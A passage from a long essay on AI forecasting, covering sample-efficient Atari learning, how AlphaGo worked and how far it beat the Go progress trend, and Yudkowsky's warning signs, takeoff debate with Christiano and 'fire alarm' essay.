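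Tsividis and colleagues built a program, EMPA, that starts with some of this knowledge. It assumes the world contains objects, some of which pursue goals, and it works out the rules by making things touch each other. They compared it with 300 people on 90 games simpler than Atari's. In 79 games, EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human level, while in 67 games an improved version of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people. But EMPA received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels, and it expressed its theories in a language designed for describing such games. The experiment shows how much practice the right prior knowledge can save, but the researchers had to supply that knowledge.

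Other researchers cut the practice time without building in this kind of knowledge. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) modified Agent57 to learn more from each experience. Their system passed the baseline in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play.

A separate line of work limited programs to the two hours of practice the human tester had. The benchmark, Atari 100K, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which takes 111 minutes. EfficientZero reached the human level on average in 2021. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues did the same with much less computing in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023). Their system, BBF, has a far larger network than DQN and makes 32 times as many weight updates per action. It also partly resets the weights periodically to keep the network from fitting its early experience too closely. After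 two hours of play per game, BBF roughly matched what DQN had achieved after 256 hours.

These averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. EfficientZero beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games, and BBF did so in 12. As of 2023, no system had beaten the tester in all 26 with two hours of practice. The benchmark also omits the games that demand the most exploration. Kapturowski and colleagues warned that allowing so little practice encourages researchers to focus on games where exploring is easy.

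Researchers were still working on both problems in late 2026. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five BBF networks and raised the average score from 0.84 of the human level to 0.96, using about eight times as much computation. Because the researchers had limited computing power, both scores come from versions that updated their weights only a quarter as often as the original BBF. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports tests on a "challenging set" of ten games.

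A forecaster who had named "human-level play on Atari" as a signpost could therefore have counted it as passed in 2015, when DQN came close to the tester in about half the games, or in 2020, when Agent57 beat the baseline in all of them. If the phrase meant learning every game as quickly as the tester did, the signpost had still not been passed in 2023.

### What carried over from one task to another

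DQN's strongest lesson was that neural networks and reinforcement learning could work together in many different games. In the early 1990s, a program named TD-Gammon had combined them to reach superhuman strength at backgammon by playing against itself. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Mnih and colleagues recall that many people believed the approach worked only in backgammon, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. Researchers had also found that combining neural networks with DQN's kind of learning could make the estimates diverge, so most of them used simpler functions. Good results in dozens of dissimilar games are harder to explain as a special case than one more success in a single game would have been.

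What DQN learned transferred much less well than its learning method did. In one game Tsividis and colleagues used, the player must catch butterflies before they touch all the cocoons. The improved version of DQN won the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps, then failed to win the fifth within a million steps because the obstacles were arranged slightly differently, a change that gave people no trouble.

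The Atari results also did not show how well such methods would work without a game's conveniences. Every Atari game keeps score, and a program can restart it millions of times at almost no cost. A program that learned a company's accounting by trial and error would get feedback much less often, and its mistakes would cost money.

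## How far ahead of expectations was AlphaGo?

AlphaGo combined neural networks that learn from experience, like the one in DQN, with Monte Carlo tree search, which the strongest Go programs already used. It beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, about eight years before Coulom and Bostrom had expected a program to reach that level. By Bostrom's reckoning, this was an above-trend result, meaning that it came clearly earlier than the past rate of improvement implied. But other people had extrapolated the same progress to a much earlier date than theirs, and AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than previous Go programs, so how far ahead of the trend it was is open to dispute.

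### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A Go program has to choose which of about 250 legal moves to examine and evaluate who is winning in the resulting positions. DeepMind trained a policy network to select moves and a value network to evaluate positions.

The policy network takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability. Silver and Hassabis (2016) explained in *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, that the team first trained the network to imitate human experts. It learned from 30 million moves from their games until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%.

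There is no particular reason to expect a network that only imitates players to become better than them. DeepMind therefore made a second policy network, which began with the same weights as the first and then improved by playing against versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Silver and Hassabis reported that the improved network could beat leading Go programs without looking ahead.

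The value network has almost the same structure, but its output is a single number, the estimated chance of winning from a given position. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) describes how DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. Successive positions in one game differ by a single stone and share the same winner, so a network trained on whole games could memorise who won them. The finished network could score an unfinished Go position, which programmers had failed to do by hand.

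The tree search brings the networks together. AlphaGo builds up a tree of moves as earlier programs did, but it chooses which move to follow by a different rule, taking the one with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to, P is the probability the policy network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has passed through the current position, and c is a constant.

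Under the older rule, a move with no playouts has an infinitely large bonus, so a program must try all 250 moves once before it can concentrate on any of them. AlphaGo can ignore most of them. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move that the policy network rated at 40%, and that the search has already tried 39 times, still gets a bonus of 0.4 × 10 / 40, or 0.1. An untried move rated at 0.1% gets only 0.001 × 10 / 1, or 0.01, so the search may never try it. This saves a lot of work, but AlphaGo can miss a strong move that its policy network rates as very unlikely.

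When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages two evaluations of it, the value network's estimate and the result of a single playout, in which a smaller and much faster network picks the moves to the end of the game. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the ratings DeepMind measured for each part, about 2,200 with the value network alone and about 2,400 with playouts alone. The complete program rated about 2,900. A 500-point lead means winning roughly 95% of games, so the combination was far better than either part, presumably because the two make different mistakes.

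The finished version of AlphaGo used the policy network that only imitated people to guide its search, because the search worked better with it than with the network improved through self-play. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) offers the likely explanation that human experts choose a varied range of good moves, while self-play trains a network to settle on the single best one. A search needs several candidates to compare. The self-play network was still useful, because a value network trained on its games was better than one trained on the imitation network's games.

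According to Silver and Hassabis, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Simon had expected a computer chess champion to win by searching selectively, as AlphaGo did, but he had not expected it to learn from examples which moves to leave out.

### The matches

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against the leading Go programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games. It beat them even when they started with four free moves. A version that ran on many machines won every game against the other programs and 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

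The larger version played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional (the highest rank is 9-dan), in London between 5 and 9 October 2015. It won all five formal games and three of five faster, informal ones, for a total score of 8–2. That score corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, or roughly one amateur dan. AlphaGo was clearly the stronger player, but the result did not suggest that it could beat the best players in the world.

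Lee Sedol was a much stronger player than Fan. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the match with Lee, Brundage (2016) estimated Lee's rating at around 3,500. DeepMind had rated the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan at 3,140, which implies that it would have won about 11% of its games against Lee. DeepMind spent the five months between the matches improving the program and later rated the March version at 3,739, which implies a win rate of about 80%. AlphaGo did win four of the five games, but the agreement is partly luck, because five games is a small sample and ratings based on games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate its gains.

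AlphaGo won the first three games in Seoul. In the fourth it was ahead until Lee's 78th move, which many professionals called the "divine move". Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, later explained that the program had rated the move as unlikely and did not find the right continuation after it. Searches that neglect improbable moves have this weakness. Lee won that game and AlphaGo won the fifth. In June, Huang said the team had corrected the fault.

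Around the new year of 2017, an updated version of AlphaGo played 60 online games against professionals, nearly all of them at high speed, and won every one. In May it beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, winning the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Three games are too few to prove that it was the better player, but Grace considers 2017 a reasonable date for top human-level play because in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version Ke had faced.

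### Measuring AlphaGo against past progress

Go programs had improved by about one stone, or one dan, a year for three decades, as Grace found in 2013. Bostrom's 2014 forecast of about a decade used the same rate, so it implies that the best program was about ten dan short of the champion:

10 dan ÷ 1 dan a year = 10 years, or about 2024.

AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and Ke in 2017, seven or eight years earlier than Bostrom had projected. To cover ten dan in two or three years, programs would have had to gain between three and five dan a year. Bostrom's projection was conditional on programs continuing to improve at the same rate, but they improved faster.

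The calculation treats every dan as an equal step, but professional grades are much closer together than amateur ones, so counting grades overstates how far programs still had to go. Elo points are a better unit. Crazy Stone was rated slightly under 2,000 in DeepMind's tests, and Lee was rated about 3,500, a gap of about 1,500 points. If an amateur dan is worth 230 points and programs gained one dan a year, they would have closed the gap in about six and a half years, in 2022. By this measure, AlphaGo was six years early rather than eight.

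By a third calculation, AlphaGo arrived late. Brundage reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs in 2011 and predicted that they would surpass people in four years, by 2015. Yamashita was extrapolating from a few years after the invention of Monte Carlo tree search. Progress then slowed, at least as measured by the highest rank that programs held on the KGS Go server, and a forecaster who repeated the exercise in early 2015 would probably have chosen a later date. Two people who extrapolated the same progress three years apart reached dates nine years apart. When a trend is that sensitive to its starting point, a result has to beat it by a large margin to count as breaking it. Six years is a large margin, but it depends on the trend that people could see in 2014 and 2015, and no one could have told from the 2011 trend that progress was about to slow.

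### How much did hardware explain?

Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, thought AlphaGo was impressive but less sudden than it looked. He argued that people should account for the hardware, data and staff behind the jump before crediting all of it to DeepMind's algorithms.

DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes, allowing two seconds a move. The last column of the table shows how many years of ordinary progress each version's lead over Crazy Stone represents, taking Crazy Stone's rating as 2,000 and ordinary progress as 230 points a year. Graphics processors are chips designed to draw images, but they also run neural networks quickly.

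| Setup | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Elo rating | Years ahead of Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 0.8 |
| One machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 3.2 |
| One machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 3.7 |
| One machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 3.9 |
| Many machines | 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 4.1 |
| Many machines | 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 4.7 |
| Many machines (played Fan Hui) | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 5.0 |
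| Many machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 5.1 |

More hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Brundage pointed out that the smallest version was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no better than Zen19X, a new version of Zen that used neural networks and briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016. Crazy Stone had no graphics processors. He wrote that nobody could tell from this evidence how much stronger AlphaGo was than its rivals on equal hardware.

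But the table also contains evidence against his argument. More than half of the gain from the smallest version to the largest came from adding a second graphics processor, which a hobbyist could have afforded. With two, AlphaGo was already more than three years ahead of Crazy Stone. The move from one machine with eight graphics processors to the large system that played Fan added just 250 points, or about one more year. The smallest version may have done badly because one graphics processor could not evaluate enough positions in two seconds, in which case its result is weak evidence about the quality of the method.

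Facebook's experience supports the same conclusion. Its program darkfmcts3 also combined neural networks with tree search, and the largest version used 64 graphics processors, eight times as many as the best single-machine AlphaGo. It reached 5 dan on KGS, a high amateur rank, while Brundage placed AlphaGo in the low professional range. The comparison is rough because darkfmcts3 had only eight ordinary processors, but buying more graphics processors was evidently not enough to match AlphaGo.

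The ordinary rate of progress already includes better hardware. Grace's evidence was consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the one-stone yearly improvement in Go programs. Hardware can therefore help explain why AlphaGo was early only to the extent that AlphaGo used more of it than Go programs would have had anyway.

Brundage's points about people and data are harder to quantify. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's program, and many earlier Go programs were the work of individuals. David Silver and Aja Huang, two of the project's leading researchers, were experts on computer Go. The DeepMind team also assembled a large collection of human games and supplied some features of Go by hand to help the search. Brundage contrasted this with a hypothetical result in which DeepMind applied DQN to Go unchanged and won, which would have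 been much stronger evidence of progress towards general AI.

He also thought the timing of the effort affected the size of the jump. If DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, with the same methods and much better hardware, its first program might have gone straight from amateur level to well beyond the best professionals. If it had started ten or twenty years earlier, the program would probably have stayed below them. So a jump can be large because nobody had tried hard recently, not only because someone had a new idea.

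Brundage backed this view with a forecast. He plotted AlphaGo's rating against the number of graphics processors and extended the line to about five minutes per move, 150 times as long as in DeepMind's tests. The line reached roughly Lee's level, even assuming no improvement to the program. Since DeepMind was also improving the program, Brundage gave it a very good chance of winning, and it won. This supports his claim that people can predict such results from hardware. However, he had AlphaGo's ratings, which nobody outside DeepMind had seen before January 2016. A forecaster in 2014 would have had to guess that a company was about to put 15 or more people and a large computer system to work on Go.

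### What forecasters said beforehand

Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected a computer to need at least another ten years to beat an elite professional. Coulom had said about ten. But Brundage knew of no careful survey of expert opinion, and he found people who had disagreed. A year before, he had asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, when a program would surpass people at Go. Bowling said five years at most. According to one participant in a meeting of game AI researchers around the same time, people there generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

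Forecasting websites give a better record because they store each forecast with its date. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) that forecasters on one such site, Metaculus, gave a Go program a 30% chance of beating a professional before the Fan Hui match and 90% after it. A user posted the question, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015), on 22 December 2015. Fan had already lost by then, but DeepMind did not reveal the result until 27 January 2016, so the forecast moved because of the announcement rather than the match.

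The starting figure of 30% is less pessimistic than it sounds, because the question covered only 2016. If the chance were 30% every year, a program would more likely than not beat a professional by the end of 2017. Someone who expected a 50% chance of a win within ten years, spread evenly from year to year, would have given about 7% for 2016. The difference is partly because the question allowed any professional, while Coulom was thinking of the top players. The public also knew by late 2015 that Google and Facebook were working on Go. Even so, although the date surprised the Metaculus forecasters, they had not thought the event was remote.

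After the announcement, people were also fairly confident that AlphaGo would beat Lee. On Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), which drew 571 forecasters, AlphaGo became the favourite on 9 February, a month before play began. Its forecast chance of winning was about 65% on the eve of the match, and almost the same on Metaculus. The Good Judgment Open question stayed open until after AlphaGo had won its first two games, so the final forecast of 98% is not a real prediction.

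Those two games may have made forecasters overconfident. In Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, 73 people gave Lee a 25% chance, which implies that AlphaGo had about a 91% chance of winning each game (0.91³ ≈ 0.75). Lee won the second of the three. Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) opened the following January, days after the 60 online wins. Forecasters settled on 1%, and no human beat AlphaGo that year. About a year before that question opened, people still doubted that a program would soon beat any professional.

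### Yudkowsky and Christiano on smooth progress

In September 2021, Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as part of a debate over how AI would develop on the way to systems that transform the world. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, in which each powerful system follows a slightly weaker one already in use. Yudkowsky expected abrupt jumps and considered AlphaGo an example of one.

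Christiano mainly argued that large jumps happen where few people have been working. Until 2014 hardly anyone spent serious money on Go, so a large laboratory could quickly find improvements that individual programmers had missed. In a field that already attracts enormous investment, competitors have made the easy improvements, and further progress comes in small steps. Christiano expected companies to spend trillions of dollars on AI before it became powerful enough to take over its own development, and that much investment would make a surprise like AlphaGo unlikely.

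He also disputed the size of the jump. He estimated that the best programs of 2012 played at about 4 or 5 dan, and that the version that beat Fan around four years later was four or five stones stronger. Extra computing power explained one of those stones. Programs had previously improved by a stone a year, so the result was close to schedule. He relied on Grace's graph, which was published before AlphaGo existed, so he had not chosen the measure to fit the outcome.

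His estimate rose during the conversation. When he included the successor programs of 2017, he first put DeepMind about six years ahead. He then measured strength in Elo points instead of stones. The later program was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, a lead of 11 years. After allowing for more hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on roughly ten years, which he agreed was much more than he had first said. He added that he had also understated how much of the gap came from reaching Lee's level.

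Yudkowsky objected that progress nearly always looks orderly afterwards. He didn't recall anyone in AI saying a year ahead that programs were about to beat strong professionals and then the world champion. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his point with an imaginary AI whose intelligence triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. A minor journal publishes a paper about the AI in the year its IQ rises from 5 to 15, and all of society changes in the year it rises from 66 to 200. Once researchers find the right measure, they can draw a smooth curve through both years, but the curve would not have helped anyone prepare.

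Yudkowsky also argued that a technology's effects can jump even when the technology itself develops gradually. AlphaGo borrowed much more than it added, including neural networks, tree search and reinforcement learning, so one could say that its ingredients had developed gradually. Go strength still jumped, because the last few ingredients made the others far more useful. He argued that the same could happen with AI that can improve itself, even if nearly all of its technology already existed in weaker systems.

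Christiano replied that anyone who claims such surprises as support for a theory should say beforehand what the theory predicts. This was a fair complaint, since Yudkowsky had not forecast AlphaGo's victory. When Christiano asked for bets on future developments, the two struggled to find events on which they clearly disagreed. Yudkowsky also remembered the most skilled forecasters giving AlphaGo about a 20% chance against Lee. When a reader pointed to public forecasts of about 65%, he said he had meant only those top forecasters, not everyone on the forecasting sites.

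But Christiano had not forecast AlphaGo either, and his explanation depends on what counts as the field. In 2014, computer Go was a small field with little funding. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was large and well funded, and Google and Facebook were already competing in it. DeepMind applied its methods to Go. If applying methods from a well-funded field to a neglected problem is enough for a jump, heavy spending on AI as a whole does not rule out more jumps, because the main competitors will have neglected other problems. It does make a jump less likely in whatever they are all trying to improve.

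### Years, hardware and effort

Someone forecasting in 2014 when a program would reach champion level at Go needed to know how program strength was changing over time. AlphaGo was about six years ahead of that trend, measured in Elo points. Even if DeepMind's hardware and staff explain the lead, the forecast would still have been wrong by about six years, and anyone whose plans depended on it would have been unprepared.

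Judging whether DeepMind had found a much better method requires comparing programs on similar hardware. By that comparison, AlphaGo was less than one year ahead of expectations with a single graphics processor and nearly four years ahead with eight. The higher figure is more convincing because AlphaGo's strength changed little between four graphics processors and eight, so it no longer depended heavily on the exact hardware.

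Testing Christiano's claim requires a third measure, the strength gained per unit of money or skilled work. He guessed that Go ratings plotted against research spending would form a reasonably smooth curve, but admitted that he did not know the history in much detail. Yudkowsky had no such curve either. Drawing one would require knowing how much time and money went into Crazy Stone, Zen and earlier programs, and much of that was unrecorded work by individual programmers.

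## What did Eliezer Yudkowsky name in advance, and what did he conclude?

Yudkowsky named three signs that little time might remain before AGI: a single neural network design learning many old computer games, a neural network program playing Go far better than the trend implied, and a jump in machines' ability to write programs. He set them out publicly on 27 January 2016, after the first two had happened. He said he had named the Go sign earlier in private, but he put only the programming sign on public record in advance. He didn't predict AlphaGo's success, and he lost money betting against it.

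### The statement of 27 January 2016

Yudkowsky wrote the statement on Facebook on the day DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. He explained that people occasionally asked him for signs that time might be short, and that those outside the field could easily become alarmed too soon. He counted AlphaGo as such a sign, but not Deep Blue's win over Kasparov or robotic cars.

The sign Yudkowsky had named in private was "sharply above-trend performance at Go from a neural algorithm". A Go champion built like Deep Blue would not have counted, because it would not have used a neural network. A neural network that became champion in about 2024, when Coulom and Bostrom expected a program to do so, would not have counted either, because it would have been on trend. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend. Measured in Elo points, the lead was closer to six years,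 which is still well above trend. Nobody else can check what he said in private, or whether he named other signs there that never appeared.

Go masters play largely by intuition, which Yudkowsky attributed to the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain. The cortex's way of learning happens to work well even on a task like Go. AlphaGo's networks seemed to have acquired a similar intuition from examples and practice, and DeepMind had already used one network design to learn dozens of Atari games. He took these results as a sign that artificial neural networks were starting to generalise as the cortex does.

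Yudkowsky concluded that human intelligence is "not that complicated" and that existing algorithms were already touching on its foundations. This was a claim about the difficulty of the whole problem, and he was careful not to say that deep learning itself would lead to AGI. Researchers may need many decades of discoveries to match the brain's way of learning if it is extremely intricate, but if it is fairly simple, only a few discoveries may remain, and someone could make them soon. He didn't say how many years he had in mind.

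Yudkowsky's argument works only if AlphaGo owed its strength mainly to general learning. Its networks could match the leading Go programs without looking ahead, which supports him. But the full program also relied on tree search, human games and some handmade features, and it needed far more practice than a person could get in a lifetime. A machine can match a master's judgement without learning as the master did, so AlphaGo was weaker evidence about the human brain than about what neural networks could do.

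Yudkowsky did not explain why robotic cars were not a sign. Presumably he thought that engineers could make a car drive itself by combining many components designed for driving, much as IBM had built Deep Blue for chess.

Yudkowsky also concluded that new ideas can produce sudden jumps in ability even when an AI is not improving itself. He added that this had already been obvious to him, so AlphaGo could hardly have changed his mind. He thought AlphaGo was valuable because other people could interpret the evidence more easily.

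### The match against Lee Sedol

Yudkowsky drew more conclusions during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March and had to qualify some of them within days. He wrote a commentary after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. The Future of Life Institute, a research and campaigning organisation, republished it on 15 March.

Professionals had thought that the early games were close and that AlphaGo was making mistakes. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, suggested that Lee had been losing steadily without anyone noticing. AlphaGo plays to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would give up ten points of territory to make a half-point win slightly safer, so a person judging the game by territory would see an even board. Yudkowsky compared people who believed they had spotted one of AlphaGo's mistakes to people who believe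 they can see a profitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye.

He also argued that AlphaGo showed how quickly AI could advance. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that going from landing one person on Mars to overpopulating it had taken only five months, the time between AlphaGo's matches against Fan and Lee. One company with an important insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else without buying components from the companies that sold Go programs. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson that AI would advance this way.

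After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying that AlphaGo's loss had surprised him and had at least partly invalidated what he had written. He now thought that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that some of the moves that looked stupid really were stupid. He used the term "Kasparov window" for the range of ability in which a machine is superhuman in some respects but a person can still find its flaws and sometimes win. He thought this range might be wider than he had assumed.

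The correction concerned how well AlphaGo played, and Yudkowsky left his claims about the speed of progress unchanged. But he had overstated part of the evidence for them. DeepMind's Atari system, DQN, used a separate network for each game and was far from superhuman in many of them. Yudkowsky described it as a single program that had learned superhuman play in dozens of games.

Yudkowsky made one successful forecast. During the first game, he wrote on Twitter that a score of three games to two, for either player, would surprise him most. DeepMind had chosen the date in advance, and it would have been quite a coincidence if AlphaGo had been exactly as good as Lee on that date. AlphaGo won four games to one, which fit his forecast about the margin, but he had not predicted who would win.

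### Who lost money on AlphaGo?

People later argued online about whether AlphaGo had surprised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation where Yudkowsky worked. One had been in MIRI's office that week and remembered people there recognising the result as the kind of thing they had been warning about, though nobody had predicted it exactly. Another remembered everyone being surprised that it had happened before the 2020s or 2030s. A third quoted someone who admitted having "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains".

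In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published on 20 October 2017, Yudkowsky (2017) mentioned his bets and said in the same sentence that he would not have predicted AlphaGo. He did not describe the bets there, but in 2021 he recalled betting in line with top forecasters who, as he remembered it, gave AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. So he probably bet on Lee, some weeks after declaring that AlphaGo was a sign.

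The post was mainly about AlphaGo Zero, the version that won 89 of 100 games against the program that had beaten Ke Jie. AlphaGo Zero used one network instead of the earlier two, had no hand-designed Go features, and was trained without human games. It was superhuman after three days of self-play. This removed one objection to the 2016 argument, since a Go program evidently did not need human examples to acquire good judgement.

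Yudkowsky also thought AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson, who had expected AI to depend heavily on accumulated knowledge about each task and on specialised components from many companies. DeepMind had stopped using centuries of human knowledge about Go, and the program had improved. Hanson replied that a single firm can sometimes make a large advance in one product, but that this is rare and most progress comes from many small improvements. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn to play it well.

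His lost bets don't discredit the sign, because someone can think an event would be important without expecting it soon. In fact, the event can only change their mind if they weren't already sure it was coming. The bets do limit the credit he deserves, since he had thought about what a strong neural network Go program would mean but was wrong about how soon one would beat the best players.

### The fire alarm essay

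In October 2017 Yudkowsky also published "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" on MIRI's blog (MIRI, *October 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). In the essay, he argued that no event before AGI itself would make everyone agree that AGI was close.

The title refers to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had been just as likely to report it, someone would have done so in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³), but five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the student reported the smoke only 10% of the time.

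The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened without good reason. Each person tries to appear calm while checking the others, sees that they look calm too, and decides that there is probably no danger. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm solves this by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it can still have this effect.

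He expected the signs of AGI to be ambiguous, like the smoke, because people could always say a task had turned out to be easier than it looked. He also thought leading researchers were using criteria that would give no useful warning. Some would believe AGI was near only when they could see how to build it, or when their own work stopped feeling difficult. Others were waiting for an AI that seemed impressively intelligent in conversation, and he thought that by then it would already be AGI. Conversational AI has since impressed many people, who still disagree about whether it is AGI.

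Yudkowsky took his historical evidence from aviation and nuclear physics. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one. Neither man could yet see how to solve his problem. Yudkowsky argued that this feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two, and that people outside the leading project know even less. His examples show that experts can be badly wrong about developments only a few years away, but because he chose two famous mistakes, they don't show how often experts make them.

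Yudkowsky argued in the essay that work on making AGI safe should begin at once, without waiting for a signal that it was time. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that if astronomers saw an alien spacecraft that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing immediately.

### What could AI not do within two years?

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other said that programs would not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas.

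Yudkowsky didn't name the conference, but he said that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was there. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a panel on human-level AI that fits the description, held on 7 January 2017 with Hassabis, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio among the speakers. Yudkowsky attended that conference. If this was the panel, the two years ended in January 2019.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. A program is given one sentence of the pair and has to choose what the pronoun refers to, so guessing gives 50%. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010 because people answer such questions easily and a program apparently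 needed common sense to do the same.

The panellist was narrowly right. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than chance on the original set scored 57.1% in 2018. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports later scores of 72.5% in May 2019, 89.0% on a related set in June and 90.1% in November, so programs passed 80% about five months after the deadline. Yudkowsky had reported a score of up to 70% within months of the panel, which doesn't fit these results unless it came from a different set of sentences.

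Levesque's colleagues had thought that a high score would show real understanding, though several people had warned them that it might not. In 2011 Hofstadter, who had been wrong about what a champion chess program would need, told Davis by email that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student could find a solution. Vid Kocijan, whose system scored 72.5%, was a graduate student at the time. Kocijan and colleagues, including two people who helped develop the test, now agree that success at it does not show common sense, let alone intelligence. Programs did what had seemed to require understanding, and experts then concluded that the task had not required it, as Yudkowsky expected would happen with signs of AGI.

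Yudkowsky took the panel's silence as evidence that the researchers' confidence that AGI was far off did not rest on a real model of future progress. One detailed reply to the essay called this unfair and argued that a pause was a reasonable response to a good question. Even someone with an excellent model would need time to search through many unimpressive tasks and decide what "very confident" meant. They would also risk embarrassment if they were wrong, and with Hassabis in the room, naming a task might prompt DeepMind to attempt it. Another reader pointed out that scientists can forecast the climate without being able to forecast the weather, so a long-range forecast of AI need not depend on a two-year one.

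Yudkowsky had better evidence in a survey of 352 AI researchers. The survey asked some of them when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they answered 121 years. It asked others the same question about every task, and they answered 44 years. The answers should be similar, since occupations consist of tasks. But the first group had already estimated dates for several particular occupations, and one reader suggested that they had kept making each date later than the last. The answers were still inconsistent, which is a good reason not to rely much on either date.

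### Who had named Go as a late sign?

In the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people had given Go as an example of what we would see shortly before AGI. A reader asked who had said this, because they had only heard that an AI Go champion was ten or more years away. Someone else replied that Go had been on their own list, and that AI's success at Go had made them far more worried, though less worried than many people they knew. That list was private, as was Yudkowsky's own warning sign.

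At least one public source had named Go as an important sign before AlphaGo. The 1997 New York Times article treated a computer victory over a human Go champion as a sign of progress towards human intelligence, but it did not say how much time would remain. The claim that people had named Go as one of the last signs has much less support.

### Do people need an alarm?

Grace (2021) agreed that embarrassment makes people react too little to danger, but argued that Yudkowsky was wrong about alarms. In a filmed repetition of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm ringing, the person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do, then responded readily to a person in an official-looking vest. Her evidence is mostly videos and anecdotes, but it is enough to show that an alarm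 doesn't reliably end a group's hesitation.

She thought that real alarms work in several more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, alert those too far away to see the smoke, and make an unbearable noise. In a school or university residence, they signal that someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. They also give nervous people something to point to besides their own judgement when they leave. Evidence about AI can help in this last way without convincing everybody. Someone who feels foolish saying that AI seems frightening can instead mention a survey of researchers or a surprising new system.

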